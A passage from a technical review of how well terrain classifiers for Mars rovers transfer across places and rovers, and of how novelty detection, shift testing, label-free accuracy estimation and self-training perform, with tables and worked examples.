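Wagstaff and colleagues trained a second network in the same way to sort images from Mars orbit into six categories, such as crater and dark dune. It scored 99.1% on training images and 90.6% on test images, a much smaller drop than the rover network's. They note that the orbiter surveys the whole planet from a fixed orbit, so its mix of images stays stable. The task was also easier, with six categories instead of the rover network's 24. For the rover, they concluded that people would have to label new images periodically and update the network.

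*Deep Mars* included no network trained from scratch, so it couldn't show how much the Earth photographs had helped. In 2025, Zhao, Liu and colleagues measured this with orbital images rather than rover images. They labelled landforms such as craters and mounds around the landing site of China's Zhurong rover in Utopia Planitia and around Oxia Planum, the planned landing site of Europe's ExoMars rover. Each network then trained on just 20 labelled local images per landform.

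| Training before the local labels | Utopia Planitia | Oxia Planum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 79.9% |
| Earth photographs | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Earth photographs, then 16,150 labelled images from across Mars | 96.2% | 97.5% |

The Earth photographs raised accuracy by 12 to 15 points, and the intermediate Mars training added nearly three more. With that Mars training, even five labelled images per landform were enough for about 92% accuracy in both regions.

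The intermediate training made more difference when the team mapped two whole scenes, using between 7 and 21 labelled examples per landform. It raised agreement with a hand-drawn map from 84.6% to 93.9% in Utopia Planitia and from 80.2% to 90.8% at Oxia Planum. A likely reason is that people tend to pick clear examples for a test set, while a map also includes the hard-to-classify ground between them, which a rover has to drive over too.

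*Mars-Bench* (Purohit, Gajera and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods far more widely, with more than 19,000 runs on 20 labelled datasets assembled from three rovers and two orbiters. Networks that started from random weights did worst. Networks did best when the pretrained part was kept fixed and only a new output stage was trained on the Mars labels. Retraining the whole network, as Wagstaff and colleagues had done, ranked between the two. Full retraining may have done worse than training only the output stage because many of the datasets are small, which could let a network memorise its few Mars examples.

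They also tested which Earth images work better for pretraining. On four classification tasks, a network pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs beat three networks pretrained on Earth satellite data, even though satellite images share the view from above with the orbital datasets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint, because the ImageNet network was trained on 14 million images and each satellite network on a million or fewer. The satellite networks were also designed for many colour bands, so the team had to fill the extra inputs with copies of the one or three bands in the Mars images.

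Purohit and colleagues suggest that a large model pretrained on Mars images would do better than either kind. They found no such model to test, but the gain that Zhao and colleagues got from intermediate Mars training gives the prediction some support.

### Models that get no labels from Mars

*Deep Learning Obstacle Detection on a Planetary Rover* (Spee, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, includes a direct test of label-free transfer, in which a model trained only on terrain on Earth is scored on labelled images from Mars. Spee produced 364 labelled images by driving a small rover around the European Space Agency's indoor Mars Yard. The yard has sand, pebbles, flat rocks, boulders and a single lamp that simulates the sun. Spee trained a compact network on these images to classify each pixel as hazardous rock or background, then scored it on images from the yard and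 from Mars.

| Training | Overlap score (IoU) in the yard | Overlap score (IoU) on Mars images |
|---|---|---|
| Yard images only | 0.815 | 0.063 |
| Mars images, then yard images | 0.795 | 0.212 |

Detections from the network that did best in the yard barely overlapped with the labelled rocks on Mars. Elsewhere in the thesis, the same small network design scored between 0.67 and 0.90 on the Mars images after training on Mars images, so the images were not simply too hard for a network of that size.

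Some of the gap may come from the labels. To label the yard images, Spee used a program that searched for "rock taller than 15cm", then picked the best of its outputs by eye or corrected them by hand. If the people who labelled the Mars images also marked low or small rocks, the detector lost points for leaving out rocks it had learned to ignore. An overlap score also doesn't show whether the detector missed rocks or marked too much other ground as rock.

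The network in the second row of the table was trained on Mars images and then fine-tuned on yard images, after which it scored only 0.212 on Mars. A team that tunes a Mars classifier on its own test yard, perhaps to prepare for a demonstration, could make it worse for the mission.

Spee chose the yard-only network because the thesis was about driving in the yard, and notes that the other network would suit a rover whose destination was less certain. Spee used tests in the yard to derive a theoretical collision probability of about 8 in 10 million per rock, and suggests that a rover could operate for months. That estimate applies only where the detector finds rocks as reliably as it did in the yard, and the score of 0.063 is a strong reason to doubt that it would do so on Mars.

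Vision-language models, which give text answers to written questions about images, can also transfer without labels. Purohit and colleagues gave two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, written definitions of the categories and up to 500 test images per task. The table compares their F1 scores with those of three much smaller vision-language models that the team fine-tuned on Mars labels for four of the tasks.

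| Task | Gemini, no Mars labels | GPT, no Mars labels | Three small models, fine-tuned on Mars labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain types present in a rover image | 0.84 | 0.70 | not tested |
| Main subject of a rover image (36 categories) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Landform seen from orbit (15 categories) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.45–0.53 |
| Crater types seen from orbit | 0.41 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Frost or no frost, from orbit | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.95–0.99 |
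| Dusty or clear air, from orbit | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.96–0.99 |

The comparison is clearest for frost detection. About half the images show frost, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Gemini was right 50% of the time and GPT 43%, while small models trained on Mars labels were nearly perfect. Labels helped less with identifying the main subject of a rover image, where both large models beat all three small ones without being given labels. The developers of Gemini and GPT don't publish their training data, which may well include captioned photographs of Mars, so the large models may have learned from some Mars labels too. The team also used versions of both models from May 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how the vision-language models of late 2026 would perform.

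The terrain score of 0.84 comes from a task much easier than the one a rover faces. The model only had to list which of seven categories, such as rock, sky or shadow, appeared in the picture, without locating them. A program that always answered "loose ground, rock and sky" might also do well. Experts who reviewed the terrain datasets found the labels for soil, sand and gravel so inconsistent that Purohit and colleagues merged them. The task therefore did not test whether a model can distinguish sand from firmer soil, which it would need to do to warn a rover about soft sand.

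A model with no local labels can also fail when it is moved to a new area within Mars. Before adding their local examples, Zhao and colleagues used the network trained on images from across Mars to map the scene in Utopia Planitia. The network had scored 94% on images from its own collection. The scene contains pitted cones, which are small hills with a hollow at the top, and the network had no category for them. It labelled individual cones as craters, which have a similar shape from above, and clusters of cones as crater fields or textured terrain. It also labelled parts of the scene as curved dunes and "mixed terrain", neither of which the team found in the area. With a handful of local labels, networks began to recognise the cones.

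### One rover's model on another rover's images

When Perseverance landed in 2021, nine years after Curiosity, volunteers had already labelled thousands of Curiosity's images for AI4Mars. *Mixed-domain Training Improves Multi-Mission Terrain Segmentation* (Vincent, Yepremyan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether those labels could also be used for the new rover, using 16,064 labelled training images from Curiosity and 1,321 from Perseverance. The paper's network assigns each pixel one of the four AI4Mars terrain types.

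The researchers started from two versions of a network pretrained on ImageNet, one using the photographs' category labels and the other using contrastive training, which needs no labels. In contrastive training, a program alters each photograph in two ways, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give similar outputs for the two versions and different outputs for different photographs. The researchers then trained both networks on Mars labels, so the study combines fine-tuned transfer with cross-rover transfer.

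| Tested on | Pretraining | Trained on the same rover only | Trained on both rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | With labels | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Curiosity | Contrastive | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Perseverance | With labels | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| Perseverance | Contrastive | 73.2% | 79.6% |

Adding Curiosity's images raised accuracy on Perseverance by 6 to 8 points. Adding Perseverance's images hardly changed accuracy on Curiosity, which was already high.

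The combined set is both larger and more varied than either of its parts, so the gain could have come from the extra images alone. Vincent and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 1,321 training images each time. They varied the share of Perseverance images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and ran each mix several times with different randomly chosen images. When they tested on Perseverance, mixed sets did better than sets from either rover alone, so variety helped even when the number of images stayed the same. But none of these small sets did as well on average as the full 17,385 images, so quantity mattered too.

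In a second series, the authors held the total at 16,064 images, so Perseverance could supply at most 8% of them. Accuracy on Perseverance images rose as their share grew. Results also varied with which images were picked at random, and the authors argue that a larger set helps partly because it is more likely to include the important ones.

The worst result came from training only on Perseverance and testing on Curiosity. Performance fell by more than 50% compared with the network trained on everything, which had an accuracy of 97%. The paper doesn't specify whether the drop is 50 percentage points or half of the original score, but either way the network classified fewer than half of the pixels correctly.

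The reverse test is closer to what a new mission faces, because labeled images exist for the older rover but not for the newer one. Vincent and colleagues plot the accuracy of a network trained only on Curiosity images when it is tested on Perseverance images, but they do not state the number in the text.

### Why the two rovers' scores differ

The two sets of images differ in many ways besides the ground at the two landing sites, so these results do not measure the difference in ground alone.

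| | Curiosity | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 16,064 | 1,321 |
| Sites visited | 77 | 5 |
| Colour of training images | Grey | Colour |
| Colour of test images | Grey | Grey |
| Test images | 322 | 49, from four Martian days |
| Who labelled the test images | Three experts, keeping only pixels on which all agreed | One expert |
| Extra categories | Rover body, distant background | None |
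| Most common ground | Bedrock | Soil |

It is doubtful that Perseverance's small training set is the main reason for its low scores, although Vincent and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause. In another experiment, they cut the combined training set to 1% of its size, which left 173 images, about 160 of them from Curiosity. The network still scored above 90% on Curiosity. Yet with all 1,321 of Perseverance's own images, the better network reached only 73.2% on Perseverance, so something besides the number of images must differ between the two rovers.

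The gap between the two rovers' scores may come partly from the test sets. Curiosity's test keeps only the pixels on which three experts agree, which removes much of the ambiguous ground, while Perseverance's uses a single expert's labels and leaves more of it in. The Curiosity networks also had labels for the rover's own body and for everything more than 30 m away, and identifying those pixels is probably easier than telling soil from sand. Both differences would make 97% easier to reach on Curiosity. Perseverance's score also rests on only 49 images from four days of driving, so it may reflect one patch of ground as much as the whole landing site.

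Colour is another possible cause. The Perseverance networks were trained on colour images and tested on grey ones, so there was a shift even when both sets came from the same rover. Colour could also explain why mixed training sets did better at a fixed size. Vincent and colleagues credit the variety of ground at Curiosity's 77 sites, but every Curiosity image in the mix was also grey, which may have helped. Converting the 1,321 colour images to grey and retraining would separate the two explanations.

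The fixed-size runs rule out the number of training images as the cause of the drop of more than 50%. Networks trained on the same number of images, about 330 of them from Curiosity, did nearly as well on Curiosity as the other mixes. The paper attributes the drop to the absence of Curiosity images and the small number of sites that Perseverance had visited. Missing categories may also account for part of it. A network trained only on Perseverance images has no label for "rover" or "background", so if the Curiosity test counted those pixels, the network got them all wrong. If they made up 30% of the test pixels, for example, they would explain 30 points of the drop without any difference in terrain.

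The experiment shows that a model can fail badly on another rover's images, but not whether the ground, the camera or the list of labels was responsible. In these runs, a few hundred labelled images from Curiosity were still enough to prevent most of the drop in performance on that rover.

The runs with fewer labels suggest that labels from another rover can replace some of the target rover's own. With 20% of the combined set, the contrastive network trained on about 3,500 images, fewer than 300 of them from Perseverance. Vincent and colleagues report that it kept 92.5% of the accuracy it reached on Perseverance with the full set, which would be 73.6%, but they also describe the loss as 3.5%, which would leave about 76%. On either figure, it did at least as well as the network trained only on Perseverance's 1,321 images.

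Purohit and colleagues left AI4Mars out of their 2025 collection because experts found errors in the volunteers' annotations. Vincent and colleagues tested their networks on expert labels, so these errors don't affect the test labels, but the networks may have learned some of them in training. The 2025 collection includes separate terrain datasets for Curiosity and for the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity, so other researchers can run cross-rover tests with expert-reviewed labels.

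The most worrying result for rover safety in the 2022 study is that the contrastive network, trained with the standard method on images from both rovers, found only 12% of the big-rock pixels on Perseverance. Its overall accuracy in this comparison was 79.5%. Vincent and colleagues then changed the training penalty to give more weight to errors on rare terrain types and on types the network was currently missing. The share of big-rock pixels found rose to 48%, but overall accuracy fell to 77.2%, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the network that found less of the big rock.

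## How well methods detect unfamiliar terrain

Researchers needed labelled images from the new place to measure the losses in the transfer experiments. A rover team would like a warning before labelling any images, and several families of methods try to provide one from unlabelled images alone. Some score a single pixel or image, some test whether a batch of images differs from the training data, and some estimate the classifier's accuracy. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a detector might find every odd-looking rock in an image without showing how often the classifier confuses soil with sand.

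### Scores for a single pixel or image

A novelty score is a number that should be high when an input is unlike the training data. Software computes it for each pixel or image and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Five scores, or variants of them, recur in research on roads and terrain.

The simplest is the maximum softmax score,

1 − max_k p(type k)

which is one minus the classifier's confidence in its chosen label. It needs no extra training, but it is high only when the classifier hesitates between the labels it already has.

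The energy score uses the raw scores z that the network produces before the softmax:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it gives the same confidence for scores of 2 and 0 as for scores of 12 and 10. The energy score also depends on how large the raw scores are. It relies on networks' tendency to produce larger raw scores for familiar inputs.

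Mahalanobis distance works on the network's features, the list of numbers in one of its inner layers. The team runs the training images through the network, records the average feature list μ_k for each ground type, and computes the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new pixel with features f, the software computes

D²_k = (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k)

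for every type and keeps the smallest value. If the features are uncorrelated, D² is simply the sum of the squared distances from the average, with each distance counted in standard deviations.

To measure ensemble disagreement, the team trains several networks from different random starting weights and gives them all the same pixel. The score is

H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

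where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k is the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even split. Suppose one network gives sand a probability of 0.99 and another gives soil 0.99. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693, and each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.056, so the disagreement is 0.637. If both networks had given 0.5 to each type, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. Such a pixel is ambiguous, but it need not be new.

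Reconstruction error comes from a separate network, often an autoencoder, which squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The autoencoder trains only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n original pixel values x and the rebuilt values x̂:

(1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

### A confident label for new ground

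An invented example shows how these scores can contradict each other. Suppose a network reduces each pixel to two uncorrelated features, brightness b and roughness r, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the training images, sand averages (6, 2) and soil averages (4, 4). The network's raw scores are

z_sand = 6b + 2r − 20 and z_soil = 4b + 4r − 16

If both features follow bell curves and sand and soil are equally common, no other formula separates them better. The rover then encounters a bright mineral crust with feature values (10, 3), which is neither sand nor soil. The raw scores are 46 for sand and 36 for soil, so the classifier labels the crust sand with 99.995% confidence. The crust's squared distance from average sand is 4² + 1² = 17, and only about one in 5,000 real sand pixels is at least that far from the average.

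| Pixel | Features | Label and confidence | Maximum softmax score | Energy score | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sand | (6, 2) | Sand, 98% | 0.018 | −20.0 | 0 |
| Between sand and soil | (5, 3) | Tie, 50% | 0.50 | −16.7 | 2 |
| Bright crust, new | (10, 3) | Sand, 99.995% | 0.00005 | −46.0 | 17 |
| Dark smooth ground, new | (3, 0) | Sand, 88% | 0.12 | 1.9 | 13 |

The maximum softmax score ranks the crust as the most familiar pixel in the table and the pixel tied between two known types as the most novel. The energy score correctly identifies the dark ground as new, but it also ranks the crust as the most familiar, because the raw scores keep growing as a pixel gets brighter. Mahalanobis distance detects both new types here. It would miss a crust that was as bright and rough as sand and differed only in colour, since this network has no feature for colour.

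Real networks also give familiar labels to unfamiliar images. In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (2019), a network trained on everyday photographs labelled images from the Curiosity rover. Its most common labels for the Martian surface were "sand viper" and "nematode", and it labelled the rover's wheels "waffle iron".

### False alarms on roads and trails

The largest body of comparable results comes from road driving. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares about 25 methods for flagging objects, such as lost cargo, that fall outside the 19 classes in a standard dataset of city scenes. One of its measures is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of known pixels a method flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the unknown pixels.

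The Obstacle Track test collection has 327 images, including night and snow scenes that look quite unlike the training images. The Lost and Found test collection has 1,043 images with the same kind of lighting, camera and location as the training images.

| Method | False alarms, Obstacle Track | False alarms, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Ensemble | 77.2% | 82.0% |
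| Density of features | 46.4% | 10.4% |
| Rebuilding the image from its predicted labels | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Feature comparison for each class (PixOOD) | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| Rejection by all known classes (RbA), with example outliers | 0.08% | 22.6% |
| Separate outlier module (UEM), with example outliers | 0.10% | 1.5% |

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal when unknown ground is rare. Suppose unknown ground covers 1% of the pixels and the detector catches 95% of it. About one flagged pixel in 18 is then really unknown at a false-alarm rate of 16.6%, compared with more than nine in ten at a rate of 0.08%.

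Ensembles are a standard way to measure uncertainty, but the choice of score may explain the surprising result here. The ensemble entry used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes disagreement between the models with ordinary ambiguity. Shoeb and colleagues warn that this entropy reliably indicates novelty only when no familiar inputs are ambiguous. Familiar terrain is often ambiguous, for example where sand thins out over bedrock.

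RbA had the fewest false alarms of any method on Obstacle Track, but on Lost and Found it flagged more than a fifth of the known pixels. Another method in the survey had a false alarm rate of 0.2% on one road dataset and 100% on another. Even a nearly perfect score on one road dataset therefore did not predict the score on another, and the difference between roads and Mars is much larger.

The best figures also depend on help that a rover team wouldn't have. Both RbA and UEM were trained on example outliers, such as everyday objects pasted into road scenes. A team preparing for Mars would have to guess which outliers to use. This training can also make the classifier worse on known classes, whose average overlap score fell by 1.6 and 2.5 points in two of the survey's own experiments. Choosing a threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels requires labelled unknown pixels, and for some methods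 a small change in the threshold changes the result sharply. The evaluators also counted only pixels on the road, where an obstacle stands out against fairly uniform asphalt, and a rover has no such region to restrict the search to.

Off-road tests, like road tests, focus mostly on objects. In *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on off-road scenes made up mostly of natural features such as dirt, grass and sky. The generator edits each new image to look more typical of the training data while staying close to the original. In one case it blended a vehicle into the mud behind it. The software then compares the two versions in the feature space of a pretrained vision-language model, because comparing raw pixel values produced too many false alarms.

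The method was tested on two public collections, RUGD and RELLIS-3D, and scored by average precision over all detection rates, where 1 is perfect. One version reached 0.724 on RUGD but only 0.475 on RELLIS-3D, and another reached 0.709 and 0.568. A much simpler method, which measures the distance to the nearest stored training feature, reached 0.705 and 0.536. The generator took about 18 seconds per image. A faster sampling procedure would cut that to about 1.8 seconds with a slight loss of accuracy.

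The unknowns in this test were vehicles, buildings and people. Dirt and grass counted as known, so the scores don't show whether the method could recognise a new kind of ground. *Lightweight Uncertainty Quantification with Simplex Semantic Segmentation for Terrain Traversability* (2024) has a similar limitation. Its method, trained on RELLIS-3D, gave high uncertainty to pigs and fire but low uncertainty to a field, which is much closer to the case that matters here, unfamiliar ground.

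Testing on ground types is difficult partly because people find the ground hard to label. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Planetary Robotic Terrain Segmentation*, Müller, Durner and colleagues (2023) compared uncertainty methods on images from Curiosity's mission. They point out that labellers usually leave a large part of each image blank, so nobody can check predictions there, and a standard network may give those regions any label. Those regions probably include much of the ground where a warning would be most useful.

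An uncertainty estimate can still help a vehicle without being a good novelty detector. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban et al., 2026) combines such estimates with a network that fills in unseen parts of the map, and reports up to 80% fewer navigation errors in tests on a real vehicle. This figure is for both changes together, so it doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

### Novelty in images from Curiosity

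In *VAD4Space*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors using data from 477 images that Curiosity's colour camera took on Mars between 2012 and 2017. Two experts had drawn boxes around anything geologically novel. The detectors trained on 9,302 small tiles of typical ground, and the test set contained 426 typical and 430 novel tiles.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel tile scores higher than a randomly chosen typical one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best detector, PatchCore, scored 0.81. It measures how far a new tile's features lie from the nearest features stored from the training tiles. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.70, about the same as the 0.705 that an earlier study reached with an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Reconstruction error can miss unfamiliar images because a good generative network can rebuild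 even these accurately.

PatchCore's AUROC of 0.81 came from a test in which half of the tiles were novel. When Genilotti and colleagues reduced the novel share to 5%, its AUROC was still 0.80, but its average precision fell from 0.75 to 0.16. Its F1 score was 0.25, so precision and recall can't both have been above 25%. These figures are rough, because the test included only about 22 novel tiles if the team kept all 426 typical ones.

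In the last test, 5% of the training tiles were novel. PatchCore's AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than guessing. Once PatchCore has stored features from a few drill holes or meteorites, a new drill hole lies close to a stored one and no longer looks novel. The Mahalanobis detector hardly changed, at 0.71, and another detector rose from 0.51 to 0.70. Contaminated data shouldn't improve a detector, so chance may explain part of these differences. On orbital images of the Moon, the same contamination lowered PatchCore's AUROC only from 0.65 to 0.64.

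The contaminated test is the realistic one for a rover team, because nobody can check every training image for unusual ground. It measured how well methods detect scientifically interesting ground rather than dangerous ground, and some of the features in the novel tiles are safe to drive over. These features include meteorites, mineral veins and exposed bedrock, as well as drill holes, piles of drill powder and brushed patches left by the rover itself.

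Ranking images for scientists is easier than raising alarms because a ranking needs no threshold. *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* used features from a network trained on Earth photographs to choose Curiosity images one at a time, each as different as possible from those already chosen. The method scored 91.5 out of 100 for how quickly its first 300 choices covered the different image classes, compared with 39.5 for a simpler ranking. Its first ten choices covered eight classes, including wheels, while the last ten all showed ground. The features were therefore good at separating rover parts from terrain, but this test provides little evidence of how well they separate one kind of terrain from another.

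### Testing whether a batch has shifted

A team can use a two-sample test to check whether the new place as a whole differs from the old one, which a single-pixel score can't establish. The test compares a batch of source images with a batch of target images and gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both batches had come from the same place.

To test features, the team runs both batches through the network, averages the features of each batch and measures the distance between the two averages. A program then shuffles all the images into two random groups of the original sizes and measures the distance again, doing this 999 times in total. If only four of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the estimated probability of getting a distance that large by chance is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%. A more sensitive version trains a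 classifier to tell source from target images, like the one that estimates the divergence in the error bound. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on images kept out of its training, the batches differ.

The team can also test the predicted labels. Let r_S be the share of n_S source patches that the terrain classifier calls sand, r_T the share of n_T target patches, and r the share in both batches together. The test computes

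z = (r_T − r_S) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n_S + 1/n_T) )

If the classifier labels 200 of 1,000 source patches (20%) and 135 of 500 target patches (27%) as sand, a two-proportion z-test gives z = 3.07. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 2 of 1,000 comparisons.

This calculation assumes that the patches are independent, but patches from one image usually show the same ground. Suppose the 500 target patches come from 20 images and all the patches in an image are alike. The batch then contains about as much information as 20 independent patches, z falls to about 0.7, and chance could easily explain the gap. Images taken a few metres apart on the same drive cause a milder version of this problem.

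With enough data, a test will detect differences that don't matter. With a million independent patches from each place, a rise in the share of sand from 20.0% to 20.2% gives a z-score of about 3.5. Any comparison between an Earth test yard and Mars will show a shift that the team already knew about, if only because the cameras differ.

Detecting a shift does not show how much accuracy a classifier has lost. Wagstaff and colleagues compared two designs for labelling Curiosity images, one with a single network and one with a separate network for each camera. The design with separate networks lost far more accuracy between the validation and test periods. But both designs classified the same images, so a test for shift in those images would have given the same result for both.

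A harmful shift can also escape detection. Suppose sand covers 20% of the source environment and soil covers the rest. The classifier finds 95% of the sand and mislabels 1% of the soil as sand, so it labels 19.8% of the ground as sand. In the new environment, sand covers 40% of the ground but looks different, and the classifier finds only 48% of it. If it still mislabels 1% of the soil, it again labels 19.8% of the ground as sand. A test on predicted labels would find no change, although the error rate has risen from 1.8% to 21.4%. A test on features might detect this shift, because the new sand looks different. But that test would probably miss a hazard that appears in five images out of 500, because so few images hardly move the average.

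### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods also estimate the classifier's accuracy in the new place. Garg and colleagues tested one called average thresholded confidence, which needs labelled source images that the classifier did not train on.

1. Measure the classifier's error on these source images.
2. Find the confidence threshold t for which the share of source images below t equals that error.
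3. Count the share of target images below t, and report that share as the target error.

If the classifier gets 80 of 1,000 source images wrong, the threshold t is set so that exactly 80 of those images have confidence below it, perhaps at 0.71. If 190 of 1,000 target images fall below 0.71, the estimated accuracy in the new place is 81%. For the estimate to be correct, the number of images below t must equal the number of errors in both places, but they don't have to be the same images.

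The bright crust violates this condition. Suppose it covers 15% of the new environment and the other 85% is like the source environment. The classifier labels the crust as sand with a confidence above any reasonable threshold, so the method counts every crust pixel as correct. It estimates an error of 0.85 × 8%, or 6.8%, when the true error is 21.8%. The estimated accuracy of 93.2% is higher than the 92% measured in the source environment.

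Test results fit this explanation, since the method's estimates were worst when the target images showed new varieties of known classes. Another reason for doubt is that the link between confidence and accuracy can change even on a single rover. On Curiosity's images, the confident predictions of Wagstaff and colleagues' network became less accurate from one period of the mission to the next.

Another estimator uses disagreement between models. A team trains the same kind of network twice, with different random starting weights, and estimates the error as the share of target images on which the two disagree. To see why this can work, suppose nine training runs in ten label a certain kind of pixel soil and the tenth labels it sand. Two runs picked at random disagree on such a pixel with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If 90% of these pixels really are soil and the rest are sand, a single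 run is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, also 18%.

The two numbers match because the share of runs that choose a label equals the share of cases in which that label is right. This is a form of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct predictions. Distribution shift can destroy calibration, for example if every run labels the crust as sand, so that they all agree and are all wrong. Networks trained on the same source images are likely to share such mistakes. The ensemble's poor results on unknown road objects are consistent with this, although they come from a different task.

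In a variant of this method, the team trains many networks and plots their agreement in the source environment against their agreement in the target environment. It then fits a line to these points and uses it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. This works only if accuracy follows the same line as agreement, and confirming that requires labels from the target environment. As the two-worlds example showed, every estimator needs some assumption of this kind.

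### Unfamiliar ground and unsafe ground

Even a perfect novelty detector would only identify unfamiliar ground, while a driver needs to know whether the ground is safe. *STONE Dataset* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference because its labels mark unfamiliar ground as unsafe. The data come from 43 drives near Seoul, in which a person drove a tracked robot through farmland and mountainous terrain, around lakes and across construction sites. Software then labelled the surrounding ground without any human labelling.

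The software builds a three-dimensional surface from laser measurements, divides the scene into small cubes, and computes the height, slope and roughness of the surface in each. It then calculates the average and covariance of these features along the robot's path, and uses them to compute every other cube's squared Mahalanobis distance from that average. If the three features follow a normal distribution, 95% of ground like the ground the robot drove over lies within a squared distance of 7.81. The software labels cubes within this limit "potentially traversable" and all others "non-traversable".

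The robot never tried to cross the ground labeled "non-traversable". Some of it is surely impassable, such as the dense roadside bush in one of the paper's examples, which the labels correctly separate from low plants. But the distance grows in every direction from the average, so the software can also reject ground for being too flat. Suppose the driven ground had an average slope of 9 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, and the features are uncorrelated. A level patch of average height and roughness then has a squared distance of (9/3)² = 9, which is over the limit. Ground well above or below the driven route can get the same label because of its height alone. By construction, about 5% of ground just like the driven ground also falls outside the limit.

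Labelling hazardous terrain as traversable is more dangerous than labelling safe terrain as non-traversable. If a patch of deep mud has the same height, slope and roughness as the path, its distance from the path on these measures is zero, so the automatic method labels it "potentially traversable". Park and colleagues report an overlap score of 62.8% on the non-traversable label for their best model, which uses cameras and laser data, and 35.5% for the best model with cameras alone. These scores measure how well a model reproduces the automatic labels, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce both kinds of error.

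A novelty score reflects only how terrain differs from the training data, but safety also depends on the vehicle. Müller, Boerdijk and colleagues (2026) note in *Trinity* that dense grass may be no trouble for a tracked vehicle but can stop a small wheeled one. If both vehicles use the same classifier, the grass gets the same novelty score on both.

### Ground that looks familiar and behaves differently

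Apart from STONE's labels, every score, test and estimate described so far uses only images, so none can distinguish firm ground from a thin crust over loose sand if both produce the same image. STONE's laser measurements can't distinguish them either when their surfaces have the same shape.

In *Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments Using Proprioceptive Measurements*, Jiang, Liu and Qian (2025) cite the NASA rover Spirit, which got stuck in soft ground, as evidence that cameras can't capture what lies beneath a deformable surface. They propose sending a legged robot ahead to measure the ground with each step. *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026) describes measuring how strongly the ground resists penetration to predict wheel slip and the risk of getting stuck.

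Jiang, Liu and Qian's method maps ground the robot has not stepped on by assuming that the ground's strength changes gradually. The robot treats a new spot as safe only if the ground there would be strong enough even if strength fell from nearby measurements at the fastest rate the team allowed for, with a margin for uncertainty. In simulation, the robot used this rule to navigate around weak ground to two goals. On real terrain, the edge of a buried pocket of loose sand could break the assumption within a single step.

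## How well methods adapt a classifier to new terrain

A rover team can use a novelty score to detect unfamiliar ground, but the score doesn't improve the classifier. Adaptation means adjusting a trained classifier with data from the target environment. That data can be unlabelled images, measurements from the vehicle's own driving, or labels from people. Unlabelled images are the easiest to get because they are available as soon as the cameras work, whereas driving puts the vehicle at risk and labelling takes up specialists' time.

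Whichever data a team uses, it also needs to check whether the adaptation worked. This often requires the human labels that the method was designed to avoid.

### Adapting with unlabelled images

Feature alignment changes a network so that source and target images produce similar features. A common version adds a place classifier that predicts from those features which environment an image came from.

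1. Feed the network a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. Adjust the place classifier so that it separates the two batches better.
3. Adjust the feature layers so that the terrain labels on the source images stay correct but the place classifier does worse.
4. Repeat until the place classifier does little better than chance.

Aligning the features lowers the divergence D in the error bound described earlier, but it does not control λ, the error of the best joint classifier, and may raise it. Suppose sand covers 20% of the source environment and 40% of the target environment, and the classifier makes no mistakes on source images. If alignment succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both environments, so the classifier labels 20% of the target ground as sand. It therefore misses at least half of the sand, even though the place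 classifier's failure to tell the environments apart suggests that the alignment went perfectly.

Self-training uses the network's own predictions as labels. The network classifies the target images, trains on the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and then repeats the cycle. This can work well when the confident predictions are mostly right. For instance, a network that recognises bedrock in full sunlight may learn from those sunlit pixels to recognise similar bedrock in shade.

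The same process can reinforce a wrong label. In an invented example, the target environment contains a fine, soft sand that the network mistakes for soil. The network's confidence in "soil" is spread evenly between 0.60 and 1.00 over these pixels. The threshold is 0.90, and each round of retraining raises the confidence by 0.10, to a maximum of 1.00.

| Round | Average confidence in "soil" | Share used as training labels | Share labelled correctly |
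|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

Before self-training, a planner that multiplies terrain values by confidence would have rated this ground somewhat less favorable to cross than firm soil. After four rounds, it would rate the two almost the same. As in the two-worlds example, the images would not reveal the mistake.

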